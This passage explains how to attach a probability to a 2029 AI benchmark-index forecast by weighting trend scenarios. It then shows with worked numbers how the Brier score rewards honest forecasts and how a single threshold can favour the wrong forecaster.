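The question also needs a probability. Khoja gives a good example in *AI and Its Consequences*, putting an 85% chance on a score of 90% on a named benchmark by August 2026. For the 2029 question, a forecaster can estimate separately how likely the trend is to slow, continue or speed up. At its recent rate of 14 to 15 points a year, the index would rise 47 to 50 points by the deadline, slightly short of 55. Anthropic's own version of the index has recently risen 29 points a year, and at that rate the rise would be 97 points.

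Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that the trend slows, a 40% chance that it continues and a 20% chance that it speeds up, and gives the threshold a 2%, 25% and 90% chance of being reached in those three cases. The overall probability is

0.4 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 0.29.

These inputs are judgements, but anyone who disagrees can say which one they would change.

The Brier score measures how good such a probability was, and lower is better. It is (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 29% scores 0.50 if the event happens and 0.08 if it doesn't. Someone who states flatly that AI will be thousands of times more capable, and means 95%, scores 0.0025 if that happens and 0.90 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

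The rule rewards honesty. If the true chance is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q, so forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging. But a single result says little about anyone's skill, and a single threshold can reward the wrong person. Suppose an optimist gives 95%, 85%, 70% and 40% for rises of at least 35, 45, 55 and 65 points, while a sceptic gives 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%. If the index rises 50 points, the sceptic wins easily on the 55-point question, with 0.01 against 0.49. Averaged over all four, the optimist wins, with 0.17 against 0.25.
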